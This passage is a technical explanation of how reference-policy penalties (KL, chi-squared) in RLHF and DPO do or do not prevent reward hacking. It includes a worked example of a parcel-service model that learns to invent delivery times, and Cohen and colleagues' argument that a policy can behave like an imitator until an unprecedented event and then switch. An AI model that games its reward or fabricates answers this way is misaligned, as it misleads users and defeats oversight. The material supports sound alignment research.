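A small probability of harm per trip can still be too high if the harm is irreversible. Suppose the only cost is 1 for a serious injury, and the budget is 0.01 per trip. The budget then allows the robot to injure someone on one trip in a hundred. Because the budget applies to each trip separately, at least one injury is almost certain over 1,000 trips at that rate. Keeping the chance of any injury over 1,000 trips to 1% requires a budget of about 0.00001 per trip. Showing with 95% confidence that a policy meets that budget would take about 300,000 trips without an injury.

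Discounting weakens the limit further. With a discount factor of 0.99, an injury at step 500 counts as only 0.0066, so a robot certain to injure someone at that step would satisfy a budget of 0.01. Wendl and colleagues prove their theorems for discounted costs, though their experiments measure undiscounted ones. They also assume the robot can start every episode afresh, and leave strict limits on particular states and learning without resets to future work.

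Setting the budget to zero doesn't solve the problem either. SOOPER allows an action only if the predicted total cost is below the budget, and that cost can't be negative. The learned policy would therefore never take a step, and the risk of an injury would be the same as under the old controller.

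## Does a reference policy protect a language model in the same way?

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the text so far and its action is the next token (a word or part of a word), though much of the theory treats the prompt as the state and the whole reply as a single action. Developers first train the model to predict text, usually fine-tune it on example replies, and then apply reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning starts from a competent reference policy.

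In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second network, the reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of replies. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that people prefer reply a to reply b with probability

exp(r(a)) / [ exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)) ]

where r is the reward. A reply with a reward 1 higher than another's therefore wins 73% of the time. The reward model makes mistakes, especially on kinds of reply it has rarely seen, and a policy trained to maximise its scores tends to find them. Researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimisation.

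### The KL penalty

To limit the damage, developers often penalise the model for moving away from the reference policy. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reference is often the model fine-tuned on example replies, and the objective is

average learned reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the replies y that the new policy π gives to a prompt x. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. In practice, training applies the penalty token by token and gives the reward at the end of the reply.

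The best policy for this objective has a simple form, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives by setting the derivative with respect to each probability to zero:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the warehouse uses a language model to answer customers who ask about a late parcel. The model can report the tracking record, apologise without giving any information, or invent a delivery time. The true rewards for these replies are 0.7, 0.5 and 0. The reward model scores the first two correctly but gives the invented time a reward of 1.0, because people like confident answers and its training data contained no invented times.

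| | Tracking record | Apology | Invented time | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 60% | 39.9% | 0.1% | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| β = 0.1 | 89% | 8% | 3% | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| β = 0.05 | 59% | 1% | 40% | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| β = 0.02 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

At β = 0.1, customers are slightly better off than before. At β = 0.02, the policy gives every customer an invented time and gets a perfect score from the reward model.

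The KL penalty limits how far behaviour changes, but it does not lower uncertain value estimates. The invented time keeps its learned reward of 1.0 throughout. Fine-tuning multiplies the probabilities of two replies with the same learned reward by the same factor, whether the estimate rests on a thousand comparisons or none. A conservative Q-function would lower the unsupported estimate. For a reply that has become 1,000 times as common, CQL with a weight of 0.02 lowers it by about 20. The KL penalty grows with the logarithm of that ratio, so at the same weight it is only 0.14.

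The formula also keeps any reply the reference policy never gives at zero probability, and it never completely removes a bad reply that the reference policy sometimes gives. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that any policy that makes bad replies rarer than the formula does has a lower penalised reward.

### Offline and online preference training

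Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no separate reward model. It rearranges the formula so that β log(π/π_ref) serves as the reward, and trains the policy directly on the recorded comparisons. In online RLHF, the model keeps producing new replies during training, and the reward model scores them. The method is called "online" because the replies are new, though the human judgements may all have been collected before training.

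The two methods formally have the same objective, but *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that they need different coverage. Both of its positive results assume that the learned reward has a mean squared error of at most ε on replies from the reference policy, and both measure the shortfall in penalised reward.

For DPO, the reference policy has to cover every possible policy. If no policy gives any reply more than C_all times as often as the reference policy does, DPO's shortfall is at most on the order of C_all × √ε. Without that condition, a policy can fit the data to the same accuracy and still have a penalised reward of minus infinity. In the proof, the reference policy gives only two of three possible replies. The learned policy sets the probabilities of those two slightly too low and gives the remainder to the third. No recorded comparison includes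 the third reply, so DPO's loss doesn't correct the error, and the KL divergence is infinite.

Real language models give every reply some probability, so C_all is finite but enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and replies of 53 tokens, it is at least 10^249.

Online RLHF needs less coverage, because the reference policy has to cover only policies close to it. If the learned reward never exceeds R in absolute value, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most 2R/β, since training measures the divergence on the model's own replies. If C_near is the largest ratio among policies within that divergence, the shortfall is at most on the order of C_near × √ε.

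C_near is always finite, but it can be huge. A policy within 1 nat of the reference can produce, once in twenty replies, a kind of reply that the reference model would write about once in ten billion. Song and colleagues conjecture that, for this reason, RLHF with a KL penalty can't have a useful guarantee when the data cover only a single good comparator.

They also tested HyPO, which combines the two methods by adding a KL penalty on new replies to DPO. On a summarisation task with a model of 2.8 billion parameters, HyPO's summaries won 50.5% of comparisons, against 44.4% for DPO, and its divergence from the reference was 49 nats, against 69 for DPO. With a model half the size, the divergence was 27 nats for HyPO and 45 for DPO. Even a divergence of 27 nats allows very large changes in individual replies.

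### The chi-squared penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, replace the logarithm with the ratio itself. Their coverage coefficient is

C(π) = average of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over the replies that π gives

C(π) is 1 for the reference policy and 1,000 for a policy that always invents a delivery time, although the second policy's KL divergence from the reference is only 6.9 nats. Apart from constants, C(π) is the chi-squared divergence, which CQL's lower-bound theorem also uses as its distance.

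This coefficient measures how far the reward model's accuracy carries over to a new policy. If the reward model's typical error on the reference policy's replies is e, its average error on π's replies is at most about e√C(π). Subtracting β × C(π) from the learned reward leaves an overestimate of at most

e√C − βC ≤ e²/(4β)

however large C is. The policy can't gain much by moving to replies that the reward model knows little about, because the penalty grows faster than the possible error. A KL penalty can't offer this, since it may grow only as fast as log C.

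Huang and colleagues build this into DPO by changing one line. Their algorithm, χPO, replaces DPO's log z with z + log z, where z is the ratio π/π_ref. The new term corresponds to a chi-squared penalty plus a KL penalty.

| β | Invented times, KL only | True reward, KL only | Invented times, combined | True reward, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3% | 0.66 | 0.3% | 0.66 |
| 0.05 | 40% | 0.42 | 0.6% | 0.69 |
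| 0.02 | over 99.9% | 0.00 | 1.4% | 0.69 |

The choice of β still matters, because at 0.001 the combined penalty would allow 30% invented times.

The theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the list of candidate policies includes the best one under the combined penalty, and that the rewards these policies imply differ by at most V between any two replies. With probability at least 1 − δ, and with β tuned to the comparator,

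V(comparator) − V(trained policy) ≤ V × e^(2R) × √( C(comparator) × log(|Π|/δ) / n )

up to constants. On the left, V(·) is a policy's average true reward. R is the largest possible reward, |Π| the number of candidates and n the number of comparisons. Only the comparator's coverage appears, as in the guarantees from pessimism. With a single β for all comparators, √C becomes C, which makes no difference when the comparator is the reference policy, because its C is 1.

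Huang and colleagues illustrate the failure of the KL penalty with four replies. One is safe and worth 0.5, and the reference policy gives it half the time. Two others, one worth 1 and the other worth nothing, are so rare that 1,000 recorded pairs have about a 14% chance of containing neither. The data then can't show which of the two is better. If the algorithm guesses wrong, a policy trained with a KL penalty with β = 0.072 gives the worthless reply half the time, and a smaller β makes this worse. A somewhat larger β avoids most of the loss here, but Huang and colleagues also construct a harder problem in which no β works well.

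The guarantee is weak when the reward range or the KL divergence is large. If rewards range up to 5, the factor e^(2R) is about 22,000. The coefficient C is at least e raised to the KL divergence, so it exceeds 500 billion for a comparator 27 nats from its reference, the distance of Song and colleagues' closest model. No preference dataset is large enough to make the bound useful for such a comparator. The guarantee also relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption. If preferences can be circular, with a beating b, b beating c and c beating a, no algorithm can have a guarantee that depends only on one policy's coverage.

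In tests on the same summarisation task, GPT-4o compared summaries from a 1-billion-parameter model with a baseline. The table gives the percentage of comparisons the model won, averaged over three runs.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

χPO and DPO perform equally well at the usual setting, shown in the first row. But χPO tolerates a weak penalty and long training, which severely degrade DPO's performance.

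### Exploring with the starting model

A model that keeps collecting rewards can correct a wrong reward estimate, but only after it has produced the reply whose reward was misestimated. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, ask how much the starting model limits the search for replies. They count reward queries separately from sampled replies, because a human judgement or a formal proof check can require far more resources than a sample. They assume that log(π/π_ref) is linear in d features of the reply, up to a normalising constant, and that policies of this form include the optimal one for the KL-penalised objective. Their coverage coefficient, C_max, is the largest ratio, over all replies, of the optimal policy's probability to the reference policy's.

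Their lower bound concerns any algorithm that works on all problems with coefficients up to C_max and rewards up to 1. The algorithm must either query at least an eighth of all possible replies or draw a number of samples on the order of

min( C_max, e^(1/(2β)), e^(β²d/2) )

In the hard case, only one reply earns the high reward, and the learner doesn't know which. If the reference model writes that reply once in 10,000 attempts, the learner has to draw thousands of samples or search through the possible policies without guidance.

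Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, shows that good coverage is also enough. It draws many pairs of replies from the reference model and queries rewards only when a pair's features differ enough from those already scored. It then fits a reward function and explores, ignoring the estimated reward wherever the scored pairs provide too little information about it. With high probability, the resulting policy comes within ε of the best penalised policy. The number of reward queries grows with d², 1/β and 1/ε but not with C_max, while the number of samples is proportional to C_max. Even after training, each reply takes about C_max samples, up to logarithmic factors.

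Foster and colleagues also prove that changing only the training objective can't achieve the same result. No algorithm that explores only with policies of the assumed form can be efficient in both reward queries and computing time.

Good coverage at the start can also disappear during training. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) shows that the policy can get close to the best possible reward only if the KL penalty is weak. But a weak penalty lets the probability of the best replies fall exponentially before it pulls the policy back appreciably. This can happen even with exact gradients and a separate parameter for every reply.

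### When the reference policy is an imitation

All these results take the reference policy as given. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) object that the reference for a language model is usually an imitation of people, and a policy can stay close to the imitation without staying close to the people. If the customer service staff never invent delivery times but the model imitating them does so once in a thousand replies, a copy of that model has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the staff.

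It is reasonable for a careful imitator to leave such possibilities open, because its data don't show what people would do in a situation that has never come up. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal Bayesian imitator that gives some weight to every computable explanation of the data, and more to simpler ones. For each explanation, there is a second that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened, such as the millionth order, and from then on predicts whatever actions maximise reward. Since the event hasn't occurred, the data can't favour the first explanation over the second. If describing the switch takes 30 extra bits, the second keeps at least 2^(−30) of the first's weight.

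An agent can behave like the imitator until the event and then follow the twin. The theorem states that, for any unprecedented event and any reward below the maximum, some policy exceeds that reward from then on with a total KL divergence no larger than about the length of the description. For a 30-bit description, that is about 21 nats. This bound does not grow with the time the agent spends acting. More training data makes little difference, because simple events that have never happened remain common.

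To test the idea, Cohen and colleagues trained Mixtral to play a teacher, while a second copy played the student. The teacher was rewarded for positive sentiment in the student's replies and had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the sentiment model scored its silence as neutral. The first few silences used most of the budget, after which more silence was the most likely continuation and added almost no KL divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher stayed silent only part of the time. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated the original model better than the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time and better than the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time.

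Silence was at least as common in longer conversations with the same total budget, so a low divergence per token is not reassuring. These budgets were also smaller than the divergences Song and colleagues measured on much shorter texts.

The experiment supports only part of the argument. Mixtral isn't an ideal Bayesian imitator, and the teacher's silence was unhelpful but not dangerous. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not verify that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple. The experiment does show that a small budget can be enough for a lasting switch to behaviour that people would rarely show.

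The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible explanations of how people behave and gives each action the lowest probability it has under any of them. If staff invent times in 2% of replies under one explanation and never under another, the imitator gives inventing a time a probability of zero. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. As long as the set includes the true explanation, any policy within a given KL budget of this imitator is within the same budget of the people it imitates. However, nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a large model.

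There seems to be no direct published reply to this objection. A chi-squared penalty would penalise the 30-bit switch far more heavily, with a coefficient of about a billion instead of 21 nats. But it would also block many useful changes, since ordinary fine-tuning can have even larger coefficients.

### Task scores with and without a penalty

Many developers have dropped the penalty, particularly for mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, tested an alternative on dialogue and programming tasks. The reference model receives the new model's reply and either repeats it or corrects it with as few changes as possible. If the correction earns a higher reward, the new model also trains to produce it. This training pulls the new model towards a corrected version of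 its current reply, and the pull fades when there is nothing to correct.

With a model of 3 billion parameters, training without a constraint raised the reward at first but then collapsed. With a fixed KL penalty, the reward levelled off early. With the refiner, the reward kept rising while the model moved steadily away from the reference. Ma and colleagues deliberately raised the learning rate until training with a default KL penalty began to collapse, and then tuned the penalty, so the comparison may exaggerate the difference.

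They also fine-tuned a smaller programming model with DAPO, a standard algorithm, with and without the refiner. The average score on four benchmarks was 25.2% before training, 29.3% after training with DAPO alone and 33.0% with the refiner added. Training with the refiner took 48% longer.

In another experiment, from *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a stronger KL penalty reduced accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. But removing the penalty doesn't necessarily take a model far from its starting point. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) finds that models trained on checkable answers continue to rely on the starting model's features, and that this helps mainly on easy problems. Staying close to the starting model may, however, preserve earlier abilities. In *RL's Razor* (2025), the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, reliably predicted how much a model forgot.

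### Reward exploitation with and without a penalty

Higher task scores don't show whether a model has learned the task or learned to exploit flaws in the reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) says the KL penalty is meant to prevent reward hacking, but direct tests of whether it does so have had discouraging results.

The 2026 paper *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* describes training an 8-billion-parameter model on scores from another language model. The researchers tried KL penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, then had a stronger model judge the results. Reward hacking was similar at every weight. A large enough weight would have to prevent it, because the model would hardly change, but none of these weights did. The paper notes that in 2023 Gao, Schulman and Hilton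 also found no measurable benefit from the penalty.

A KL penalty can even preserve reward hacking. In the experiment from *Wrong the Same Way*, training without a penalty reduced the share of rewarded answers that were hacks by about 0.10. Raising the KL weight to 0.3 cancelled this improvement, because it pulled the model back to the starting model's mixture of hacks and honest solutions. The penalty helps only if that mixture is better than the one training would reach without it.

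Ma and colleagues did not measure reward exploitation separately, and their refiner may do little to prevent it. Suppose the parcel model invents a delivery time and the reference model replaces it with the tracking record. The learned reward falls from 1.0 to 0.7, so the rule that keeps only higher-scoring corrections discards the honest answer.
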